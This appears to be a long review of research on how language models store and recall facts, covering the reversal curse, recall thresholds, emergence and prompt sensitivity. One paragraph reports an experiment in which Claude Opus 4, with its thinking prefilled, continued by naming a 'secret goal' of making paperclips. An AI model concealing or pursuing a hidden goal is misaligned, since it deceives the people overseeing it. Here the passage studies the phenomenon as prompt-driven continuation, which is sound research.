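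Berglund and colleagues found a milder version with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they asked for the child in those pairs, it succeeded for only 33%, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This part of the study is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which facts the training text contained in which order, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals.

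A likely cause is the way models learn. Training on "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" adjusts the weights so that the film becomes more probable after the name, but it does not reward the model for making the name more probable after the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the problem partly to this training objective. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that more text does not solve the problem, because most things are mentioned so rarely that even trillions of words may not include the reverse statement. It proposes training the model on each text a second time with the word order reversed and the names left intact.

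Calderon and colleagues argue instead that models store facts in both directions but can fail to recall them in reverse. On open questions, 12 of their 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for instance, passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. In multiple choice, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers reason that a model that had stored a fact in only one direction should struggle with reverse questions in any format, so a model that can recognize the answer must have stored the fact in both.

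The weak point is that the options contain the answer. A model given four bands, including Love and Money, can retrieve what it has stored about each one, including that Bobby Paterson helped form Love and Money, and choose that band. This requires only the direct link from band to bassist.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found strong signs that models work this way. They trained six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on the invented celebrities and tested them with open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. The table shows how often the models identified the right name from the description.

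| Order in the training text | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

In the first row, as in WikiProfile, the models could choose a name that they almost never produced. In the second row, models that answered the open question almost perfectly did no better than chance when given the options. Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' habit of starting from names. If the training text put the name first, the model can recall the description that goes with each name in the list and pick the one that matches. If the text put the description first, the model recalls nothing useful from the names. One model, asked to write down the relevant fact before choosing, credited a piece of music to the wrong person on the list, although its training text named the right one. Training for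 20 passes over the text instead of three did not help.

These were small models learning invented facts in a short burst of extra training, so larger ones may be less rigid. Still, the results undermine the inference that a model that recognizes an answer has stored the link in both directions. But a model that picks the right band when it appears as an option has still stored something about that band and Paterson, which the open reverse question failed to bring out. Lin and colleagues themselves describe the curse as a weakness of backward recall.

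*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when training does overcome the reversal curse. One method hides parts of a sentence and trains the model to restore them. It raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on reverse questions about the invented celebrities from near zero to 45%. Accuracy was 0% when the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question would later ask for.

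They then compared the model's internal activity on a fact and on its reverse, and found the two far apart. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on such activity, could not distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. This suggests that the model had stored two separate entries instead of one fact that it could read in either direction. The probe could detect only simple, linear patterns, so a more complicated connection may exist. But if the second entry appears only when training requires it, the failure of a model without such training looks more like a missing entry than a stored one it cannot reach.

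Other results also suggest that the one-way storage comes from training rather than from an absolute limit of these networks. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a billion-weight model's score on reverse questions from near zero to 50% by changing the data for its extra training.

GPT-5's 9-point gap is much smaller than the collapse in Berglund and colleagues' experiment. One probable reason is that the web mentions many facts in both orders, so a large model has often learned both. Thinking shrank the gap to 2 points, which fits either reading, because a model that can write before it answers can list candidate bands and check each one in the forward direction.

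### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. Suppose that a model passes each task 90% of the time, whatever its type, and that the results are independent. It would encode 99% of the facts ($1 - 0.1^2$) and know 66% ($0.9^4$). GPT-5's rates without thinking were 95% and 62%. So the different thresholds could in principle produce a gap as large as the one in the study, even if the Wikipedia passage made no difference.

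In practice, a model's results on different questions about the same fact are not independent, because a fact that is easy in one form tends to be easy in another. The more closely the results agree, the smaller the artificial gap. Collecting eight answers to each question also removes a lot of noise. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the model gets most of the eight right on 99.5% of questions and passes all four questions 98% of the time.

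The problem is greatest for facts that a model half knows. Suppose each answer has a 60% chance of being right, whatever the prompt. The model then passes a given task 59% of the time, so it has an 84% chance of being counted as encoding the fact and a 12% chance of being counted as knowing it. The fact would usually be classed as stored but not recalled, even though the model does equally well with and without the passage.

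Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds. At 0.99, a model passes a task only if every graded answer is right. A model that gets a fact right half the time would pass less than 2% of tasks about it. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. So for many of the facts they failed to recall, they probably answered correctly every time on a priming task, but no more than half the time on at least one question. Random sampling can't account for a difference that large, so the gap between encoding and recall is real, though the definitions exaggerate its size.

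Separating the results by question direction better shows what a user would notice. Without thinking, GPT-5 knew 65% of the facts it had encoded, so it seems to have lost the other 35%. Yet for 83% of the encoded facts, it passed both direct questions, which ask in the same direction as the source text. A user asking in that direction would have trouble with only 17%, about half as many, and even this figure counts a failure on either of two wordings.

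The contrast between rare and popular facts is weakened more. A model would get encoding rates of 94.5% for rare facts and 99.5% for popular ones if it passed each priming task independently, 77% of the time for rare facts and 93% for popular ones. At the same rates, it would pass all four questions for 34% of the rare facts and 75% of the popular ones. This 40-point gap is wider than the 21-point gap that Calderon and colleagues found. A small gap in encoding next to a large gap in recall therefore doesn't show that rarity harms recall in particular, since rare facts may be a little weaker on every task. Gemini 3 Pro could still complete 94.5% of the rare facts in context, so few of them were missing altogether. However, even the facts counted as rare appear in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page.

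The comparison of direct and reverse questions still holds, because a model has to pass both questions in either direction. The comparison of thinking with no thinking also holds, because it uses the same four questions. But the recovery rate of 40–65% is probably somewhat too high, because it is based on facts that a model failed without thinking, and a few of those would have passed on a second attempt without thinking. The lower rate for unencoded facts is also based on a small sample. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts, and thinking recovered about six of them.

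### Why rewording seemed not to matter

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing, which is surprising after so many reports of large effects. They compared how often a model passed questions in the article's words with how often it passed the everyday versions. They ran 104 of these tests, one for each combination of model, thinking setting and type of question, and none showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

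These tests compare totals, so they miss flips that cancel out, as model B's did in the earlier example with four questions. Both findings can therefore be true. A user who rewords a particular question may get a different result even if neither style of question is better on average.

The design also removes some things that produced large effects elsewhere. Both versions are clear questions that a person might ask, with no odd separators or misleading templates. The marking accepts any wording of the right answer, and grading by the majority of eight answers hides most changes that come from sampling. If one of the eight changes from wrong to right, the grade usually stays the same, but a user who sees only that answer will think the new wording worked.

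In their summary for Google's research blog, Calderon and colleagues say that recall gets harder when a question differs from the context, phrasing or order in which the model learned the fact. Their results support this for context and order, but they have no evidence of their own for phrasing, at least on average.

### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The priming tasks show the model about 116 words of the article on average. If the model can work out the missing name from those words, a correct answer doesn't show that it stored the fact. The passage about Love and Money mentions Glasgow, the year 1985 and the names of the three other founders. A model that had learned from some other page that Bobby Paterson played bass with one of them could fill the gap without having stored the article's sentence.

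As a precaution, the researchers rejected details that seemed guessable and kept the model's thinking mode off. But turning off thinking stops only written reasoning, and the network may still combine several clues before it produces its first word.

Given the same passages, the smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the text alone does not reveal most of the answers to a model with little stored knowledge. But a stronger model guesses better and also stores more facts, and the rise from 14% to 98% could reflect both. A better test would use passages about events after a model's training ended. The model could not have stored those facts, so its success rate would measure only guessing.

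Without such a check, the figure of 95–98% is best read as an upper estimate of what these models have stored. The claim that thinking helps models reach stored facts depends on the same measure, but the finding that reverse questions are harder does not. When Calderon and colleagues dropped the requirement that a model encode the fact, reverse questions were still harder to answer, the difference was still small or absent in multiple choice, and thinking still narrowed it.

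### Evidence from training

One way to avoid the problem is to look for stored answers without showing the model any passage. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, did this with reinforcement learning, a form of training that adjusts the weights to favor outputs that receive a reward. The reward depended only on whether a short answer was correct. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, had them answer without reasoning beforehand, and removed every test question about a fact that occurred in the training questions.

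Accuracy on the unseen facts rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46%. The training had not taught the model those answers, so the model must have made better use of what its weights already held. Some of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer a benchmark expects, but not all of it can, since training on one set of questions usually helped on others too.

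Yang and colleagues also drew 128 answers to each test question before the training. The training repaired about 52% of the failures where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in those draws, but only 6–13% where it had never appeared. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions, accuracy stayed at about 4–5% whatever the researchers tried. Models of this size probably don't store many of the answers at all.

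The clearest evidence that a model can store a fact without being able to answer a question about it comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. All but the place of work were chosen independently at random, so a model could not deduce someone's employer from the details that came before it.

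When trained on one biography per person, the models learned to predict the first word of each detail more than 99% of the time when processing the biography. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly on average. They did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the date always came straight after the name. By Calderon and colleagues' definitions, nearly all the details were encoded, but few were known.

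Giving each person five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, solved the problem, and the model answered 96.6% of the questions correctly. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved the answers about everyone else. Something similar may happen with real text, which contains many accounts of famous people but only one or two of obscure ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to test where in a biography each detail could be read from the model's internal activity. When the model had trained on a single biography per person, the probe identified the employer with about 1% accuracy right after the person's name, and with over 99% accuracy just before the employer's name was due. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university, rather than to the person. When the model had trained on the varied biographies,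 the probe could read all six details almost perfectly right after the person's name.

A fact can therefore be in the weights even when the model can't answer a plain question about it. But the comparison to a lost key doesn't quite fit this experiment, because in the single-biography models the name alone had never led to the employer. Those models needed the name together with the sentences that followed it, and the prompt had to supply those sentences. This is why extra training on questions did not make the models answer reliably, however the researchers adjusted it.

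## The view that the answer arises from prompt and weights together

One could hold that the weights supply only part of what the computation needs and the prompt supplies the rest. On this view, the weights don't contain a finished answer, and the model answers correctly only when the weights and prompt together are enough. A user who rewords the question about the Boardwalk and then gets "Oasis" has improved the prompt. One could still say, however, that Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography models had stored the facts and merely needed an unusual cue.

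### Two thresholds borrowed from psychology

*Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model* (Li and Li, 2024) bases its version of this view on the synergistic ecphory model, which the psychologist Endel Tulving described in 1982. Ecphory is the process that combines information from a cue with the stored trace of an event. Someone who was at the Boardwalk in 1991 has a trace of the evening, and a friend's question about it is a cue. The person remembers the product of the two, which Tulving called ecphoric information.

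The model is a graph. The horizontal axis shows how much information the trace holds and how good it is, and the vertical axis shows the same for the retrieval information. Two curves divide the graph into three regions. Below the lower curve, the familiarity threshold, the person doesn't recognize the event. Between the curves, the person recognizes it but can't name it. Above the upper curve, the naming threshold, the person can name it. Both curves approach the axes but never touch them, so no amount of one kind of information can make up for a complete lack of the other.

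Li and Li put the prompt on the horizontal axis, measured by its length and quality, and the weights on the vertical axis, measured by the model's size and the amount of training. This reverses the expected roles. In Tulving's model, the trace is what the person has stored and the retrieval information comes with the cue, but here the prompt takes the place of the trace. Li and Li compare the prompt to episodic memory, the memory of personal experiences, because only the prompt gives a model a sequence of events in order. The reversal hardly affects the graph, since both ingredients are necessary either way, but it means that Tulving's findings about human cues don't automatically apply to prompts.

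Li and Li do not specify the exact shape of the curves. For illustration, suppose we score the prompt and the weights separately, multiply the two scores, and set the thresholds at 4 and 10.

| | Prompt | Weights | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, growing model | 2 | 1 | 2 | Guesses |
| | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | Guesses |
| | 2 | 3 | 6 | Recognizes Oasis but can't name it |
| | 2 | 6 | 12 | Names Oasis |
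| Same model, improving prompt | 1 | 3 | 3 | Guesses |
| | 2 | 3 | 6 | Recognizes Oasis but can't name it |
| | 4 | 3 | 12 | Names Oasis |

The upper half of the table follows Li and Li's main example, in which a point moves straight up the graph. At first the model does no better than chance, even as it grows. Its performance improves once it crosses the familiarity threshold. After it crosses the naming threshold, it has the full ability and further growth adds little. In the lower half, the point moves to the right. A large model starts high on the graph, so a short prompt is enough to take it over the threshold. Li and Li use this to explain why large models can pick up a task from a few examples.

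They claim that emergent ability and memory retrieval have the same structure, and they rely on other researchers' experiments to support this. They do not conclude that "Emergent ability is merely the retrieval of memory", and they add that retrieval might itself be a kind of emergent ability.

### Memory as an output fitted to an input

Wang and Li (2024), in *Schrodinger's Memory*, reach a similar view through mathematics. They define memory by its input and output. The input must resemble something the model has encountered before, and the output is correct if it agrees with what the model learned. They argue that whether the model has a memory is undetermined until someone asks. The title compares this to Schrödinger's cat, which is sealed in a box and is neither alive nor dead until someone looks.

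They argue that a fixed set of neurons does not hold Newton's first law, because every request would then bring back exactly the same words. This is unconvincing for language models, because sampling can produce different sentences from the same stored content. When Thinking Machines removed both sampling and rounding differences, a model gave 1,000 identical replies.

For their own explanation, Wang and Li turn to the universal approximation theorem. It states that for any continuous function $f$ on a bounded region, and any margin of error, some network of the form

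$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + \theta_j)$$

stays within that margin of $f$. Here $\sigma$ is a fixed S-shaped function and the other symbols, apart from $x$, are weights. Wang and Li add that in a language model the effective values of these weights depend on the input, so the network can fit an output to each prompt. However, the theorem only guarantees that a suitable network exists. A network that worked like a lookup table would satisfy it too.

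To test their idea, they trained small Qwen and Bloom models, with up to 1.7 billion weights, on 2,000 Chinese or 2,000 English poems. The models went through the poems 100 times and then had to produce each one from its title and author, plus the dynasty for Chinese poems. They reproduced 69–97% of the Chinese poems and over 99% of the English ones without a mistake. With longer Chinese poems, the range fell to 45–94%.

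These results show that the models can memorize, which both sides accept. The test prompts were the ones used in training, so the experiment can't show whether a different prompt would have produced a poem or whether a model could give a poem's title from its first line. The measure also counts only exact reproduction, and Wang and Li's own argument implies that fixed storage should produce identical wording. Berglund and colleagues' reversed questions are better evidence of how recall depends on the prompt.

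The word "undetermined" also goes too far. Once training ends, the weights fix the probability of every possible answer to every possible prompt. Only an observer's knowledge of those probabilities remains incomplete. A better comparison might be a glass, which is fragile before anyone drops it even though it contains no break. Similarly, a model could be disposed to answer "Oasis" to certain prompts without containing the answer as a separate item. Experiments on the network's internal activity are needed to determine whether a fact has a fixed place in it.

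### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The flat line followed by a climb in Li and Li's example comes from research on emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. In three-digit addition, a well-known case, accuracy was 1% with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

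Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, improved answers to math word problems only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. In smaller models, it made no difference or made the answers worse. This fits the idea that a prompt works only in combination with sufficient weights. Wei and colleagues stress that better training data can lower the necessary size.

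Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the marking accepts only a perfect answer. Then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

If $p$ rises from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90%, the accuracy for five-token answers rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the sharp jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

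Likewise, when a model is asked for a fact, the probability of "Oasis" may rise gradually as the prompt improves, but a user who sees one answer per prompt, or a researcher who applies a pass mark, sees only failure and then success. Li and Li's thresholds could therefore come from how the answers are scored instead of from the model.

The argument has not ended there. Wei and colleagues had already noted that some jumps occur on tasks where each answer is a single choice, so the lack of partial credit can't be the full explanation. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that gives 2,724 as the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Their survey, which they have since updated, also describes newer experiments:

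- Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes and still found jumps on two general-knowledge benchmarks with smoother measures.
- Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times.
- Zhao and colleagues trained 200–250 small networks of each size from different random starting points. Near the critical size, the networks split into a group that learned the task and a group that failed. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size.
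- Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition in any of them.

Zhao and colleagues' result suggests how both sides could be right, since learning can be abrupt in a single network and gradual across many. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the question as contested. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell propose a stricter standard, under which researchers would have to find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the new ability. A performance curve alone would not meet this standard.

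Li and Li's graph could still hold without sudden jumps. Their main claim is that the value of a prompt depends on the weights, and the dispute over scoring is mostly about how abruptly that value appears. But Gu and colleagues' result gives the storage view an equally simple explanation of a jump, which is that below a certain point the fact never gets into the weights.

### Examples that evoke an ability and examples that teach one

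Li and Li also rely on two studies of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) usually gave models 16 solved examples, such as sentences from financial news labeled positive, neutral or negative. They then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 sets of questions and 12 model setups, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. In three of four comparisons, examples with only wrong labels gave at least 92% of the benefit of correctly labeled ones.

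Other changes lowered performance more. It often fell by 3–16 points when the example texts came from an unrelated source. When random English words replaced the real labels, it fell by 5–16 points in models that predicted the label directly. When the examples no longer paired texts with labels, models did about as well as with no examples. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly show the model what kind of text and answer to expect, and that the model had already learned during training which texts go with which labels. They distinguish a model's capacity from the accuracy it shows when asked without examples.

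This finding supports Li and Li's claim that a prompt can bring out an ability, but it fits the storage view at least as well. If examples with wrong labels work almost as well as examples with right ones, the link between texts and labels must come from the weights, and the prompt only helps the model find it.

The other study, by Lu and colleagues, tested four families of models on 22 tasks. According to Berti and colleagues, the models did little better than guessing on all but two of the tasks when the prompt contained no examples. Li and Li take this as proof that the prompt and the weights are both necessary. However, one of the two exceptions tested knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memorized facts. The evidence for the joint view is therefore weakest for questions about memorized facts, the kind this report is about.

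Members of the same research group later gave 90 models extra training in following instructions. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) found that the tasks these models did well on were largely those the original models could do when given examples. They conclude that the original training limits what either kind of model can do, but they say the models extrapolate from what they read rather than merely recall it.

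Sometimes the prompt does teach the model something new. Min and colleagues themselves found that random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points on the financial news sentences. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that different parts of the network recognize a familiar task and learn a new one from examples. The balance between the two also shifts during training. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), models trained long enough on a fixed set of tasks move from a general method towards retrieving the tasks they have memorized.

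### How an answer can change as the prompt grows

Li and Li argue that if the joint view is right, a fairly small model should gain new abilities from a much longer prompt. Their suggested example is consciousness, which no one knows how to measure in a model. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) provide a more practical test. They placed ordinary words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid, then wrote out a long walk from neighbor to neighbor. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, had to continue the walk. Its score was the total probability it gave to words next to the current one.

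The score rose slowly at first and then rapidly once the prompt was long enough. The score measured probability, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain the change. Shortly before the rise, the model's internal activity for the words had taken on the grid's structure. Copying pairs of neighbors from earlier in the prompt would have produced a different curve. The model could not have stored the grid in training, so this ability needs both the prompt and the weights. But the prompt contained all the information about the grid, so the experiment shows how a model learns a new pattern, not how it recalls a fact.

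Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain why such a rise can be steep even when nothing sudden happens inside. They treat the model as weighing two possibilities, such as two ways of labeling sentences. If $c$ is one possibility, $c'$ the other and $x$ the prompt, then

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

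The first term on the right comes from training, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability for Oasis and each clue multiplies the odds by ten. The probability then rises from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. Every clue adds the same amount of evidence, but the middle two raise the probability far more than the first and last.

In the study's main tasks, which asked models to take on a certain personality, a version of this formula predicted new results with a correlation of 0.98. Another task swapped the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative", so the model had to learn labels that contradicted its training. Bigelow and colleagues did not test the recall of facts, but their formula still explains better than Li and Li's graph why a small hint can turn a wrong answer into a right one. It needs no thresholds, and it predicts that hints matter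 most when the model is already undecided.

The formula also allows a prompt to make the right answer less likely, whereas in the graph a better prompt helps every model. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) describes a detailed set of instructions that helped mid-level models with school mathematics but made more advanced ones worse, because they followed the instructions too literally. Prompts therefore can't be ranked from worst to best in one order that holds for every model.

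### Where the two views part

In one respect, the joint view and the storage view can't disagree. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that part of a prompt has exactly the same effect on the output as a small change in the weights. In a simplified version, a block of the network first combines the token $x$ with the context $C$ to give $A(C, x)$, and then multiplies the result by a matrix of weights $W$. Without the context, the first step gives $A(x)$. The change in the weights that makes up for the missing context is

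$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]\,A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W A(C,x)$, the same result as with the context in place. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to the design that Google's Gemma models use. The weight change $\Delta W$ is different for each token, and the computer never actually makes it. But the proof shows that the division between what the prompt contributes and what the weights contribute depends partly on how we describe the computation. Supporters of the storage view also accept that a model needs some prompt before it can answer.

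The views differ about how far a good prompt can make up for poor weights. On Li and Li's graph, it can do so almost without limit, as long as the weights are not useless. That is plausible for skills, such as the one in Park and colleagues' grid, but it fails for arbitrary facts. If a model had never been trained on text about one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, no prompt could have reliably led it to that person's employer without giving the answer away. The storage view predicts this case better, since a fact has to be in the weights before a cue can help.

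The two views also differ about whether a model has a definite stock of facts. Calderon and colleagues treat the Wikipedia passage as a test of whether the weights contain a fact. On the joint view, the passage is another prompt that is sufficient to produce the answer, and the number of "encoded" facts would change with the passages used. If the storage view is right, different good passages should mostly give the same result for which facts a model has. An experiment could check this by giving the model many passages about each fact.

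Allen-Zhu and Li's probes suggest that how well the joint view fits depends on how the model learned the fact. The models trained on varied biographies behaved much as if the employer were a stored item attached to the name. The joint view better describes the models trained on only one biography per person, and language models may learn many obscure facts in a similar way.

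## The view that the model predicts text and the memory comparison misleads

On this view, it is misleading to say that a language model forgot an answer and then remembered it when the question was reworded. A person who forgets a name tries to recall it and fails, but a model that answers "Joy Division" to the question about the Boardwalk has not failed at a search. It computed a probability for every possible next token from the text of the prompt, just as it does when it answers "Oasis". A reworded question is a different text, so the model has a different prediction to make.

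Training to predict the next token also does not require a model to give matching answers to two wordings of a question, because wordings that mean the same to a reader may occur in different kinds of text, with different continuations.

### What a prompt asks

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) compares three prompts: "The first person to walk on the Moon was", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" and "Twinkle twinkle". To a reader, the first calls for a fact about the world, the second for a fact about a novel and the third for a line of verse. For all three, the model has the same task of predicting which words are likely to follow, given the patterns in a vast body of human text.

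The layout of a prompt can matter as much as its content. Shanahan points out that a question about Rwanda's southern neighbor is unlikely to be followed by its answer, Burundi, in the same paragraph. Questions and answers are common, however, in plays and film scripts, where a speaker's name comes before each line. Developers therefore put a short invented script before the user's question. In the script, a knowledgeable AI answered other questions correctly, which made a correct answer the likely next line.

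Wording also carries information about who is writing. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer and $k$ a kind of text that the prompt might belong to, an ideal predictor would compute

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid k, x)$$

Without the word "club", the question about Oasis could refer to either of two places called the Boardwalk. In British writing about music, the Boardwalk is probably the club in Manchester. In American writing, it may well be the seafront at Asbury Park, New Jersey, the home base of Bruce Springsteen's E Street Band. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer is Oasis with a probability of 70% in British text and 10% in American text, and the E Street Band with a probability of 2% in British text and 50% in American text. Suppose also that "gig" suggests a British writer and "show" an American one.

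| | "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" | "Which famous band played its first show at the Boardwalk?" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the text is British | 80% | 30% |
| Probability of "Oasis" | 58% | 28% |
| Probability of "E Street Band" | 12% | 36% |

With greedy decoding, the first prompt produces Oasis and the second produces the E Street Band. The link between Oasis and the club in British text is equally strong in both columns. One word changed the estimate of what kind of text this is, which changed the answer. A real network may not compute this sum, but training pushes it toward similar results.

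In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to modern chatbots. They propose that a model first learns to imitate the many speakers and authors in its training text, and that later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model then predicts. In one of their examples, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's thinking with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". That is a stock goal of rogue machines in writing about AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that the later training encouraged it. The opening words made a certain kind of story likely and the model continued it, so it would be odd to say that the model had remembered its goal.

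Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it went on to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Training the model to change its style had also changed the facts it stated. This is only a parallel to rewording a question, though, because the researchers altered the model's weights and rewording leaves them unchanged.

### Likely answers come more easily

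*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) is the best evidence that the training task, autoregression (predicting each token from the ones before it), still shapes what models get right. It predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, because the same rule applies to every letter. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

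Thinking did not remove the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to think before answering, ranged from 47% when the correct answer was least likely to 92% when it was most likely. o1 also used more tokens when the answer was unlikely. Both models are now old, and the effect may be smaller in current ones.

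Familiar questions can prompt familiar answers in the same way. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, note that models kept giving this answer even when the riddle stressed that the surgeon was a man.

The prediction is harder to test for factual recall. An obscure band's name is unlikely text, but it also appeared rarely in training. Poor results on rare facts therefore fit both this account and the view that the model stored those facts weakly.

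### A limit on how far a rewording can move the output

Liu and Chu state the account mathematically. A network processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Let $h_0$ be the state at the end of one prompt and $h_1$ the state at the end of a reworded one, with $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. The remaining layers turn the state into a probability $\pi(y \mid h)$ for the right answer $y$.

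A first-order Taylor expansion treats this function as if it were a straight slope around $h_0$:

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{T}\, \Delta h$$

The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ records how much the log probability changes when each number in the state changes slightly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

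$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

The first factor on the right is how steep the slope is, and the second is how far the rewording moved the state. If either were close to zero, the answer would be almost equally likely with either prompt.

Suppose that a state has only two numbers and the gradient of the answer's log probability is $(0.3, 0.4)$, which has length 0.5. If the rewording moves the state by $(3, 4)$, a distance of 5, the log probability rises by 2.5, which is the limit for that distance, and the answer becomes about 12 times as likely. If the rewording moves the state by $(4, -3)$, the distance is again 5, but the change is $0.3 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0$. The change therefore depends on the direction of the movement as well as its distance.

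Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 open models with at most 4 billion weights, mainly using multiple-choice questions in the 12 templates from *ProSA*. In the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, the distance between two wordings grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The slope became gentler, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the limit rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that a language model spreads apart prompts that mean the same and must learn each one separately.

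If so, the model has no single internal version of the question that different wordings can reach, which fits the text-prediction account. But the contrast with the image classifier is weak evidence for this, because Liu and Chu rescaled only the classifier's states to length 1. Two states of that length can be at most 2 apart, so the distance of 70 shows that the language model's states were not rescaled. They may be that far apart simply because they grew longer from layer to layer. A straight slope may also be a poor approximation over such a distance, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold.

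Their results also show that a higher limit does not always mean a larger change. When they tracked the probability of a random digit instead of an answer letter, the limit was higher but the actual change between prompts was much smaller.

An intervention gives more direct evidence. Liu and Chu ran a model on one wording, replaced its hidden state partway through with the state from another wording, and then ran the remaining layers. In the 4-billion-weight Qwen1.5, the average gap in log probability between the two wordings was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12. It fell to 1.66 with the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at halfway, and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, at three quarters. The gap shrank in every model they tested. This confirms that the wording acts through these states, although under most theories two runs would become more alike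 once they share a state.

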